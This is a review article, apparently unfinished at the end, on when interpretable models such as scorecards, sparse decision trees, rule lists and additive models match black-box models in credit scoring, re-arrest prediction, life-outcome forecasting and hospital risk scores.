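# Where inherently interpretable models match black boxes, and why

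## What interpretable models are, and what counts as matching a black box

Machine learning fits a predictive rule to past examples instead of having a person write it. Banks use such rules to estimate which borrowers will default, and hospitals use them to estimate which patients will get worse. Some rules are short enough to fit on an index card. Others consist of thousands of decision trees or millions of numerical weights, and even the people who built them cannot trace how a record leads to a prediction. Researchers call these large rules black boxes and the readable ones interpretable, or transparent.

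Many practitioners expect interpretable models to be less accurate than black boxes, and on some tasks they are. On others, a scorecard or a short decision tree predicts about as well as any other model. Measuring the difference requires first defining what an interpretable model is and how close two models' accuracy must be to count as a match.

An inherently interpretable model is one where a person can follow how each prediction is computed from the model itself. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes such a model as "constrained in model form" and leaves the choice of constraint to the field that will use it. For a table of loan records, the constraint is usually size, because people can hold only a handful of items in mind at once. Interpretability is therefore a matter of degree, and a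 decision tree that is readable with eight endpoints becomes unreadable as it grows to ten thousand. In other cases, the constraint may be that the predicted risk must never fall as some input rises.

Post-hoc explanation instead uses a second method to explain the output of a black box that has already been trained. Rudin argues that if the explanation matched the black box everywhere, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. In practice the match is partial, and even an explanation that closely matches the outputs can misdescribe how the model works. Her example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, without using race. Because both inputs correlate with race in the data, a second model could reproduce many of the predictions with a rule about race, and a defendant who read that rule would wrongly conclude that the first model used race. The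 philosophers Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, find that most recent writers use "interpretable" to describe properties of the model itself, not explanations made afterwards, though they also find the concept hard to define.

### The main transparent models

Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

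Anyone can read a weight as the effect of one more unit of its input on the sum. But the model is inflexible, because each input's effect on the sum must be linear.

A scorecard is a logistic regression with a few whole-number weights, called points. Here is an invented one for loan default, with one applicant's answers.

| Condition | Points if true | Applicant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past year | +3 | Yes | 3 |
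| Uses more than 80% of available credit | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Credit history shorter than three years | +2 | No | 0 |
| Three or more loan applications in six months | +1 | No | 0 |
| Five years or more in the same job | −2 | Yes | −2 |

The total is 3. Suppose the card converts totals to a risk of default with the formula risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 0.5 × total)). The applicant's risk is then about 18%. Without the missed payment, the total would be 0 and the risk about 5%, which the applicant could work out without help.

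People have drawn up scorecards by hand since at least the 1920s. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression tends to produce inaccurate scorecards, according to Rudin. Newer algorithms such as RiskSLIM search directly over whole-number points, for instance between −10 and 10, to minimize the prediction loss plus a fixed penalty for each line on the card.

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in "leaves", each with a prediction. A sparse tree has few leaves. Algorithms that aim for the best sparse tree minimize

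(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of leaves).

With λ set to 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) uses the number of leaves as its main measure of interpretability, and cites user studies in which people found trees with fewer leaves easier to understand.

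A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces the straight lines of logistic regression with curves:

g(E[y]) = b + Σ f_j(x_j)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, g is a fixed conversion such as the log-odds above, and each f_j is a curve for one input. A reader can plot every curve and see the whole model. The risk of re-offending falls with age and then levels off, and a GAM can fit that shape better than a straight line can. An explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a GAM whose curves come from many small trees. It usually adds some pairwise terms f_ij(x_i, x_j), which a reader can plot as heat maps.

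### The black boxes, and how to score both

Boosted trees, which XGBoost and LightGBM implement, are hundreds or thousands of small decision trees whose outputs are added together. The trees are fitted in sequence, each one correcting errors left by the earlier ones. An EBM may contain as many trees, but each uses only one input or a chosen pair, so the whole model can be shown as a set of plots. Ordinary boosted trees can't be shown this way because they mix inputs freely. A random forest also uses many trees, but it grows them separately on altered copies of the data and combines their predictions by vote.

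A deep network passes its inputs through many layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps. A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on many tables. Given a new table with some labelled rows, it predicts the labels of the remaining rows without training on that table.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual score is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For loans, an AUC of 0.80 means the model gives a random defaulter a higher risk than a random repayer 80% of the time. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so a model can have a high AUC and still overstate every risk by a factor of two.

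For numerical outcomes the usual score is R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model that always predicts the mean has an R² of 0. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, complained that colleagues computed R² on the same data they had used to fit the model, where extra parameters inflate it. His remedy, now standard, is to fit the model on part of the data and score it on the rest. With small datasets, analysts repeat this over several different splits, which is called cross-validation.

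### What a fair match requires

The accuracy gap is the best black box's score minus the best interpretable model's score on the same task and data. Its size depends heavily on using the best model of each kind, as results from Andrew Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues show in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022). They trained models on two public datasets to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students were at risk of failing and which of 21,613 houses in King County, Washington, had a sale price of $645,000 or more. They reported both accuracy and precision at 25%, which is the share of correct picks among the quarter of cases that a model ranks highest. Precision at 25% suits a school that can tutor only a quarter of its students.

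| Model | Students: accuracy | Students: precision at 25% | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (black box) | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Random forest (black box) | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Extra trees (black box) | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Logistic regression (interpretable) | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Decision tree (interpretable) | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

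The apparent effect of interpretability depends on which models are compared. In precision on the student data, the decision tree scores 19 points below XGBoost, but logistic regression scores 12 points above extra trees (a variant of the random forest). The best black box and the best transparent model tie at 0.77. On houses, the best black box leads by seven points, but an analyst who tried no black box except the random forest would have found a tie. The choice of score matters too, since the same two kinds of model are within about a point of each other in plain accuracy. Bell and colleagues fitted no GAM and no optimized tree, so a better transparent model might have narrowed the seven-point gap.

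A weak black box can also come from outside machine learning. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest. It takes more than 130 inputs, and Rudin reports that three rules about age, sex and past offences match it on data from Broward County, Florida. But experts designed COMPAS from surveys, not with a standard learning algorithm. The tie is a good reason not to pay for COMPAS, but it doesn't show whether a well-tuned boosted ensemble would beat the three rules. Rudin relies on separate studies for that question.

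The opposite error is to judge all trees by a poor one. CART, a method that Breiman and three colleagues published in 1984, builds a tree greedily. It picks the question that gives the largest immediate improvement, splits the data, and repeats. Suppose that loans default when exactly one of two conditions holds. Neither condition predicts anything alone, so a greedy search sees no benefit in splitting on either, although a tree with four leaves would be perfect. Babbar and colleagues prove that for any depth limit, there are datasets on which greedy trees do barely better than a coin toss while their own method is almost always right. Their method searches combinations of questions thoroughly near the top of the tree, where a bad choice does the most harm, and uses greedy splits lower down to save time. It runs over 100 times faster than earlier exact searches, with negligible loss of accuracy.

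The greedy approach does better on real data. In the largest comparison so far, *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) ran both methods on 109 datasets. With the same depth limit, optimal trees beat CART by 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points on average. Earlier work cited by Babbar and colleagues found gaps as large as 10 points on some datasets. When van der Linden and colleagues removed CART's depth limit, it did marginally better than the optimal trees, but its trees were five times larger. The main benefit of optimization is therefore a smaller tree with the same accuracy.

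Unequal tuning explains much of the earlier disagreement over trees. van der Linden and colleagues describe one comparison in which CART could grow to a depth of 30 while a heavy size penalty held one of the optimal methods to about three leaves, and CART often performed better. Other teams left the size of their optimal trees untuned and concluded that such trees overfit, meaning that they fit chance patterns in the training data. With proper tuning, optimal trees overfitted less than greedy ones. Rudin points out that journals and conferences in the wider field often reject papers that report small gains, which rewards authors for tuning their own method more carefully than its rivals.

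Both models should also have the same inputs. Rudin objects that such comparisons assume a fixed dataset. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on fixed data. Reading the models exposed errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did. This is an advantage of working with transparent models, but it does not show that they end up more accurate, because the analyst can train a black box on the corrected data and compare again.

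Finally, a gap in performance counts only if it is large enough to matter in practice. With a million loans, a difference of 0.001 in AUC can be statistically significant yet change almost no decisions. With 200 patients, a difference of 0.05 may not reach significance, but that doesn't prove the models perform equally well. Ratios of error rates can also mislead. On a space shuttle dataset, Breiman reported that a single tree's error was almost nine times that of a random forest, but the difference was about nine mistakes against one in 14,500 test cases. The seven-point gap on houses is more substantial, because it would amount to roughly 380 visits if assessors inspected a quarter of the county's records.

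### Breiman's claim and Rudin's denial

Breiman wrote that in prediction, accuracy and simplicity "are in conflict". He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. As evidence, he compared single trees built with CART to random forests on ten datasets, and the forests made fewer errors on every one. The error fell from 12.4% to 3.4% in letter recognition and from 17.1% to 6.2% on handwritten digits, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% in predicting diabetes. He advised readers to pursue accuracy first and try to understand the model later.

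Rudin calls it a myth that models must trade accuracy for interpretability, but she limits the claim. For structured data with meaningful inputs, such as age or number of missed payments, she finds that simple and complex models often perform alike. For images, she claims only that some forms of interpretability need not reduce accuracy. She also questions whether it is fair to compare CART from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. Replying directly to Breiman in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that his "simple" models were only straight-line regressions and greedy trees. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores, had made much the same point to Breiman in 2001, but Breiman treated Hoadley's case as an exception.

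Optimization alone is unlikely to close a nine-point gap on letters, because better tree-building recovers a point or two on average and CART without a depth limit already matches shallow optimal trees. Moving from straight lines to curves probably matters more, and Breiman's table contains no GAM. His results also fit a distinction that Rudin now makes herself. She grants that complex networks dominate vision and language, where the input determines the answer, but expects interpretable models to match black boxes where the outcome stays uncertain even when all the inputs are known. Breiman's largest gaps in percentage points were on letters and digits, and one of his smallest was on diabetes.

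### Readable to whom

When two models are equally accurate, the interpretable one is preferable only if its transparency is useful to the people who use it. Bell and colleagues tested this in two online studies of 168 people each, one with school staff and the student data, the other with real-estate workers and the housing data. Each participant worked with one black box and one interpretable model, in random order. The interpretable model was either a linear regression with its formula or a decision tree with its diagram. The black box came either with no further detail or with SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a prediction into a contribution from each input. Everyone also saw how much each input mattered to the model overall. Participants were then asked to predict the model's output for one student or house and to name the input that mattered most overall.

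The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the interpretable models as a group and the black boxes as a group on either task. People predicted outputs best with the black box without SHAP in the school study, and with the black box with SHAP in the housing study. They were worst at naming the top input with the decision tree, because many picked whatever was at the root of the diagram or at one of its ends. They also rated the interpretable models as more confusing. Bell and colleagues suspect information overload, since people had less to read with a black box.

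The design helped the black boxes somewhat. The overview that everyone received already contained the answer to the second task, so a tree diagram could only distract from it. Some participants also thought that task was asking about the individual case. The surveys took nine or ten minutes on average, and the answers didn't affect any real student or homeowner. Neither task required participants to recompute a prediction or check the model for a mistake, and the list of important inputs would not have been enough to do either.

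Even so, the result limits what we can infer from calling a model interpretable. The term means that someone with time and some training can follow the model's whole computation. It does not guarantee that a teacher will understand the model in ten minutes, or that a diagram will leave the right impression of what matters. An auditor can confirm that a lender's model ignores postcodes by reading the model, but a school that wants its staff to anticipate a model's errors has to test whether they can.

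## Loan default, re-offending and life outcomes

Banks, courts and social researchers try to predict what people will do. A lender, for example, completes an applicant's file months before the applicant repays or defaults, and losing a job or falling ill in between can change the outcome. Transparent models often match black boxes on such tasks, but neither kind is very accurate. Credit scoring has the longest record, because lenders were using transparent models well before most of today's black boxes existed.

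### Scorecards against neural networks

Hoadley worked at Fair, Isaac, the credit-scoring company now called FICO. In his comment on Breiman's 2001 paper, he describes how its engineers had built scores since the 1960s. To predict whether a credit-card customer would fall seriously behind in the next six months, they might start with 24 numbers, the customer's bills and payments over the past year. From these they derived "characteristics", sometimes thousands of them, such as how often in the last six months the customer had been more than two months late. They cut each useful characteristic into ranges, gave every range a weight, and added up the weights for the ranges a customer fell into. They also used a small decision tree to sort customers into about ten groups and built a separate scorecard for each.

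Hoadley wanted to replace this system with one large scorecard and a few small corrections for particular groups. He fitted logistic regression to 36 characteristics and found that every model with 27 or more of them did equally well on the test sample, so he kept the one with 27, which had 162 weights. He called it the Fat Scorecard because a typical scorecard used about 15 characteristics. It slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had earlier trained on the same data. Hoadley then tried adding the interactions he assumed were missing, but none improved the test result.

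He suggests that the characteristics already captured much of what the network would otherwise have had to learn. For example, "more than two months late" is a nonlinear function of a year of bills and payments, which an analyst had worked out before the fitting began. Some characteristics may also have stood in for interactions. But this is one dataset, and Hoadley published no scores for it. He also had test samples from one, two and three years later, which is rare, but he used them only to compare the Fat Scorecard with a thinner one, so they don't show whether the network would have held up better or worse over time.

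In a larger test in 2018, FICO analysts rebuilt the FICO Score 9, a widely used US credit score, with neural networks and with boosted trees, using the same millions of credit files and the same hundreds of candidate variables. The black boxes improved the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic by less than 2%. This statistic is the largest difference, across all cut-off scores, between the share of defaulters and the share of repayers who score below the cut-off. The improvement was similarly small for car loans, mortgages and bank cards. FICO sells scorecards and so has an interest in the result, but it did report that its competitors' methods performed slightly better. It also reported that five analysts had spent a month on the scorecards, while one analyst built the machine-learning version in 40 hours.

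### The FICO explainability challenge

In 2018 FICO also released data on roughly 10,000 homeowners who had applied for a line of credit secured on their home, and invited researchers to build models they could explain. The task was to predict whether an applicant would be at least 90 days late on a payment within two years. Each record had 23 inputs from credit bureaus, such as the number of recent loan enquiries. About half of the applicants defaulted, because FICO had selected a high-risk group, so random guessing would be about 50% accurate.

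Rudin, in *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, reports that her team's transparent model reached 73.8% accuracy and an AUC of 0.806. The best black boxes reached about 73% and 0.80. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, explain how the model works. It has two layers and computes a risk in four steps:

1. It cuts each input into ranges and gives each range points. One input, the external risk estimate, is a summary score for which higher means safer. An applicant who scores 33 is below all four of its cut-offs (64, 71, 76 and 81) and collects points for each: 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768. Everyone with a recorded value also gets −1.094, so the total is 1.799.
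2. It groups the 23 inputs into ten "subscales", each with one to four related inputs. One covers past delinquency, and another covers how long the applicant's accounts have been open.
3. In each subscale it adds the points and converts the sum into a probability of default, as a small logistic regression would: r_k = σ(b_k + Σ f_p(x_p)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) and f_p(x_p) is the points for input p.
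4. It takes a weighted sum of the ten probabilities and converts that into the final risk: r = σ(b + Σ α_k r_k).

Chen and colleagues require the points for crossing a risk cut-off and the weights α_k to be non-negative, so the predicted risk can't fall when, for example, an applicant's record of late payments gets worse. The model resembles a small neural network, but each input feeds only one subscale, and a loan officer can read each subscale as a separate risk estimate. For one sample applicant with a predicted risk of 95.2%, the two largest contributions came from delinquency (1.973) and account age (1.947).

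The team compared it with many other models, using cross-validation with ten splits. "Binned" inputs are those the team first divided into ranges.

| Model | Type | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | Transparent | 0.738 | 0.806 |
| Single-layer additive model | Transparent | 0.736 | 0.805 |
| Logistic regression, binned inputs | Transparent | 0.731 | 0.801 |
| XGBoost, binned inputs | Black box | 0.732 | 0.800 |
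| Two-layer neural network, binned inputs | Black box | 0.731 | 0.800 |
| XGBoost, original inputs | Black box | 0.709 | 0.782 |
| Logistic regression, original inputs | Transparent | 0.699 | 0.771 |
| CART tree, binned inputs | Transparent | 0.712 | 0.771 |

The top five models are effectively tied, since the two-layer model's AUC varied between test folds with a standard deviation of 0.025, several times its lead. The second layer adds almost nothing to accuracy, but it is useful because it makes the model easier to break into parts. Binning matters much more for accuracy and raised the AUC of plain logistic regression by 0.03. Surprisingly, it also helped XGBoost, even though boosted trees choose their own cut-offs. XGBoost may have been overfitting the original inputs, in which case better tuning could also have helped. Neural networks have since reached 74.75% accuracy on data from the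 same challenge, about one point above the Duke model.

*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the team's original entry, argues that most algorithms perform almost equally well when the inputs are already meaningful. That is a reason to expect interpretable models to match black boxes here, because each of the 23 inputs meant something to a lender. Credit bureaus had already done the hard work of summarizing years of account records in these inputs.

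A team from IBM, not the Duke team, won first prize with a model that uses only six questions. Rudin gives this model an accuracy of 71.8% and an AUC of 0.62, so its brevity reduced its accuracy only a little but made it much worse at ranking applicants by risk. According to FICO, the judges scored entries on how useful the explanations were to a data scientist and how long they took to read. Rudin's team received a separate recognition award.

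### Where scorecards fall behind

A scorecard needs enough defaulters in each range of a variable to estimate that range's weight. FICO's *Combining Machine Learning with Credit Risk Scorecards* describes a home-equity portfolio in which only 0.2% of borrowers defaulted. The scorecard's weights were noisy, and an ensemble of thousands of shallow trees predicted clearly better. FICO's analysts then trained a new set of scorecards to reproduce the ensemble's scores instead of the raw outcomes. These were almost as predictive as the ensemble and stayed predictive on later data. A scorecard could therefore represent nearly all of the ensemble's predictive patterns, but the usual fitting method couldn't estimate them from so few defaults.

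A much broader comparison suggests a larger gap. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets. TabPFN-3, a tabular foundation model, had the highest mean AUC, at 0.764. CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, averaged 0.750, and logistic regression averaged 0.715. The gap of 0.05 between TabPFN-3 and logistic regression is too large to call a tie, but logistic regression was a weak representative of transparent models here. The benchmark included no scorecard or GAM, and in the FICO challenge binning alone recovered 0.03 of AUC.

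The black boxes' lead also depends on the data and on how the predictions are used. When Baesens and colleagues removed defaulters until only 0.25% of cases were defaults, CatBoost fell to 0.683, slightly below logistic regression at 0.689, while TabPFN-3 kept 0.718. FICO's tree ensemble had beaten a scorecard at a similar default rate, so trees don't consistently win or lose when defaults are rare. TabPFN-3 also underestimated the overall default rate in all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.4 percentage points, while logistic regression was off by less than 0.1 points on average. A bank that only ranks applicants can ignore such an error, but a bank that uses the predictions to set aside money for losses has to correct it.

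### Raw transaction histories

A credit file summarizes a borrower's history in a few dozen or a few hundred numbers. Banks also hold the individual records behind those numbers, and several have recently trained deep networks on them. If the summary loses useful information, a network trained on the original records could outperform any model that uses only the summary.

The digital bank Nubank has tested this on a very large scale. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes its model, nuFormer, which converts each transaction into a short sequence of symbols for the direction of the payment, the approximate amount, the date and the words of the description. The team first trains a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, to predict the next symbol in customers' histories. They then join the transformer to a second network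 that takes 291 conventional inputs, including credit-bureau scores, and train the two together to predict which customers will be 65 days late six months later.

The comparison model was LightGBM, which used only the 291 conventional inputs. The team trained both models on 203 million records and tested them on 2 million from a different period. nuFormer's AUC was 1.25% higher in relative terms. Nubank doesn't give the absolute figures, but if LightGBM scored 0.80, nuFormer would score 0.81. Braithwaite and colleagues say this is three times the gain that usually makes a new model worthwhile for the business, and it persisted over a six-month test on later data.

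The extra detail in the inputs seems to explain the gain. A neural network given only the 291 conventional inputs beat LightGBM by just 0.08%. Raw transactions did not replace the conventional inputs. In a smaller experiment with 10 million records, the transformer alone scored 2.83% below the combined model, while the conventional inputs alone scored only 0.96% below it.

Revolut, another digital bank, reports much larger gains. *PRAGMA* (2026) presents a family of transformers trained to fill in hidden parts of customers' records and then adapted to tasks such as credit scoring. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting business cash flow, puts the training data at 24 billion banking events from 26 million users. The largest version, with a billion weights, raised the AUC for predicting default within 12 months by 12.4% relative to the bank's existing model. It raised the area under the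 precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to finding the rare defaulters, by 130.2%. Size helped, since a version with 10 million weights raised the AUC by only 6.2%.

Those percentages are hard to interpret. Revolut withholds the absolute scores for commercial reasons, so a 12.4% gain could mean an AUC rising from 0.70 to 0.79, or from 0.80 to 0.90. A baseline that was weak or lacked useful inputs would make the gain look large. The bank's results on money laundering show how much inputs can matter. PRAGMA scored 47.1% lower than the existing model on a measure that combines precision and recall, and the existing model used links between customers that were not available to PRAGMA.

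Scorecards therefore seem less likely to match black boxes that can read full transaction histories, but the size of the gap is uncertain because Nubank compared nuFormer with LightGBM, another black box, and not with a scorecard. A good scorecard that matched LightGBM would trail nuFormer by about 0.01 AUC, and one that did worse than LightGBM would trail by more. Analysts might close some of the gap by finding patterns that the network uses and adding them to a scorecard as new characteristics, much as Hoadley's colleagues turned monthly bills into counts of late payments, but no experiment here tests how much.

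### Predicting re-arrest

Nearly all public argument about re-offending models concerns the COMPAS score and one dataset. The news organization ProPublica collected records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The dataset includes each person's COMPAS score and whether police arrested them again within two years. About 45% were re-arrested, so a model that always predicted no re-arrest would be right about 55% of the time.

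In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid fitted a logistic regression to these records with just two inputs, age and number of previous convictions. It was as accurate as COMPAS, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). The regression's accuracy was 67%, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). Dressel and Farid also trained a more flexible model, a nonlinear support vector machine with seven inputs, which did no better.

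CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin helped develop, finds the best short list of if-then rules and can prove that no other list of the permitted form scores better on the training data. On the Broward data it produced the three rules mentioned earlier, plus a default:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict re-arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
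- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no re-arrest.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports a mean accuracy of 66.5% for its rule lists over ten test folds, against 66.0% for COMPAS. The difference is far smaller than the standard deviation across folds, which was almost two points. COMPAS scores people from 1 to 10, but the researchers counted every score of 5 or more as a prediction of re-arrest. The comparison therefore leaves out information that a judge who sees the full score would have, such as the difference between a 5 and a 10.

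COMPAS does not represent modern black boxes well. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020), another paper from Rudin's group, makes a more relevant comparison between transparent and black-box models trained on data from Broward County and Kentucky. Several transparent models, some of which fit in a small table, predicted re-offending as well as the black boxes did, and more accurately than COMPAS or the Arnold PSA, a simple points system that courts use before trial. The study also found that models may be more accurate when analysts train them separately for each place and keep them up to date, which is hard to do with a national score.

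The Broward data have serious problems. In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein showed that ProPublica had applied its two-year cut-off to people who were not re-arrested, but not to those who were. The file therefore contained too many re-arrested people, which raised the two-year re-arrest rate from about 36% to 45%. At 36%, always predicting "no" would be right 64% of the time, so an accuracy of 66% or 67% on the uncorrected file is weak evidence of how useful a model would be in practice. The data also measure re-arrest rather than re-offending. Police do not catch everyone who commits a crime, and they arrest some people who have committed none, more often in heavily policed areas.

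Broward County may also be unusual. Dressel and Farid's best-known result was that untrained people who answered an online survey predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, some of them staff of the federal courts' administrative office, replied that COMPAS beat the individual respondents and that only their pooled answers matched it. In *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result under similar conditions, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. Their study compares people with algorithms rather than transparent models with black boxes, but it is a reason not to generalize from Broward County, and it makes the Kentucky data more valuable.

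A defendant could check the whole calculation of a model with two or three inputs, a practical advantage that accuracy scores don't measure. By contrast, Rudin says that staff enter 137 factors by hand for each COMPAS survey. If they make an error in 1% of entries, and the errors are independent, about 75% of surveys will contain at least one. She cites Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score.

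### Life outcomes

Loan and arrest records may contain too few facts for a black box to gain an advantage. The Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, gave modelers far more data. It used a study that has followed several thousand children born in large US cities around 2000. Teams received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and "grit" (perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether it had faced eviction, and whether the main caregiver had been laid off or had taken part in job training.

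The organizers released the outcomes for half of the families, used an eighth for a public leaderboard, and kept three eighths hidden for the final test. Of the 160 teams that made valid submissions, many used machine learning. The best R² was about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades, and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes, which is barely better than guessing the average.

As a benchmark, the organizers fitted a regression with four inputs. Three described the mother at the child's birth: her race or ethnicity, her education and her marital status. The fourth was the same outcome at age nine, or the closest available measure. The best submissions were only slightly better than this benchmark. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and their accuracy depended much more on the family than on the method.

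This is strong evidence that complexity improved predictions little on these data, although it isn't a clean test of transparent models against black boxes, since teams could submit either. There were also outcomes for only about 2,100 families and almost 13,000 variables, so a flexible model could easily fit chance patterns. With more families, the black boxes might have had a larger lead.

In 2024 the sociologist Ian Lundberg and colleagues investigated why the predictions had failed. They interviewed 40 of the families and combined what they heard with a standard way of dividing up a model's expected squared error:

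expected error = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(E[Y | X] − f(X))²]

Here Y is the outcome, X is the recorded inputs and f(X) is the model's prediction. The first term is the variation in outcomes among people with identical records, which no algorithm can reduce without new inputs. The second is learning error, which more data or a better algorithm can reduce. Lundberg and colleagues trace the first term to facts the survey left out, facts it recorded only roughly, and events after the last survey, such as a death in the family at age twelve when the last survey was at age nine. Where this term is large, a simple model may already be close to the best possible prediction, which may help explain why it can match a black box.

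Two later projects use far larger records, which should reduce the learning error. The Dutch PreFer challenge asks teams to predict which people aged 18 to 45 will have a child within three years. It gives them a detailed survey and government registers that cover the whole population, so researchers can compare the benefit of more detail about each person with the benefit of data on more people. Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained a transformer called life2vec on health, work and income records from Denmark, which has about six million people. They reported in 2023 that it predicted deaths over a four-year period about 11% better than their baselines, which ranged from life tables and logistic regression to other neural networks. A large network trained on detailed event histories can thus have an advantage, as one did at Nubank. Still, the correlation between life2vec's predictions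 and the actual deaths was only about 0.4.

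## Risk scores for hospital patients

Since the early 1980s, hospitals have used points-based scores to rate how ill their patients are. The data in a hospital record are usually closer to the outcome than those in a loan file or a childhood survey. For example, a model may use a day of blood tests and vital signs to predict only whether the patient survives the same stay. But doctors act on what they measure, and their treatment changes who survives. A model that accurately predicts past deaths can therefore still be a dangerous guide to treatment.

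### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, where care is cheaper and, for them, safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and on another it was higher by about 0.02. The project's researchers still judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

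They did so because another method, which produces readable if-then rules, had found that patients with asthma in the data were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there lowered their death rate below that of other patients. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned this pattern too. They knew several ways to remove it, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks contained. A network might, for instance, rate pregnant women as low-risk because they too had received aggressive treatment.

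A test score would not reveal the problem, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 20% of asthmatic patients would die if treated at home, but only 5% of those in the records died, because they received intensive care. The death rate among all patients was 11%. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs the 20% figure, P(death | asthma, treated at home), but the records contain only the 5% figure, P(death | asthma, usual care). A model that gives asthmatic patients a 5% risk will also be right about the test patients, because the same hospitals treated them in the same way. Raising the estimate to 20% would make the model safer but would probably lower its test score. In a talk, Caruana (2017) said that even a model with a test AUC of 0.95, built on data from a million patients, would not be safe to use until an expert could understand and edit it.

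Two decades after the original project, Caruana and colleagues returned to the dataset with the smaller gap, which has 46 inputs on 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. They fitted a GAM with boosted trees, then added ten pairwise terms, making the model an early explainable boosting machine. They also fitted models to a larger dataset, with 3,956 inputs on nearly 300,000 patients, to predict who would be back in hospital within 30 days of going home.

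| Model | Type | Pneumonia deaths: AUC | Readmission: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM with pairwise terms | Transparent | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| GAM | Transparent | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | Black box | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Random forest | Black box | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Logistic regression | Transparent | 0.843 | 0.752 |

The best additive model matches the best black box on both tasks. It also matches the neural networks from the 1990s, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 conference abstract. Logistic regression's AUC is 0.03 lower on readmission, so the additive model's curves improve prediction there. On pneumonia, medical experts had divided the continuous inputs into ranges for logistic regression, much as credit analysts do. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model those ranges instead of the original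 numbers, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

The asthma effect was easy to see in the additive model because asthma has its own term. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, probably for the same reason. The heart rate curve revealed a problem in the records, where 91% of patients had a rate of zero, apparently because staff had entered zero for any rate they considered normal or had not measured. An analyst can fix the asthma term by setting it to zero or a positive value. Deleting the asthma input and retraining would be less reliable, because correlated inputs such as wheezing could absorb part of the effect.

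People can still miss errors in a model they can read. The researchers in the 1990s also had readable models, but caught only the asthma effect and missed the ones for chest pain and lung disease. Correcting an error also takes knowledge from outside the data, which contain little evidence of how asthmatic patients would fare at home. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, too many for a doctor to check, so Caruana and colleagues list the terms that add most to one patient's risk. For a patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top four were all counts of hospital stays, including 19 in the past year. Such a list helps a doctor judge that prediction, but a mistake in a term that rarely ranks high could go unnoticed for years.

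### Machine learning against logistic regression

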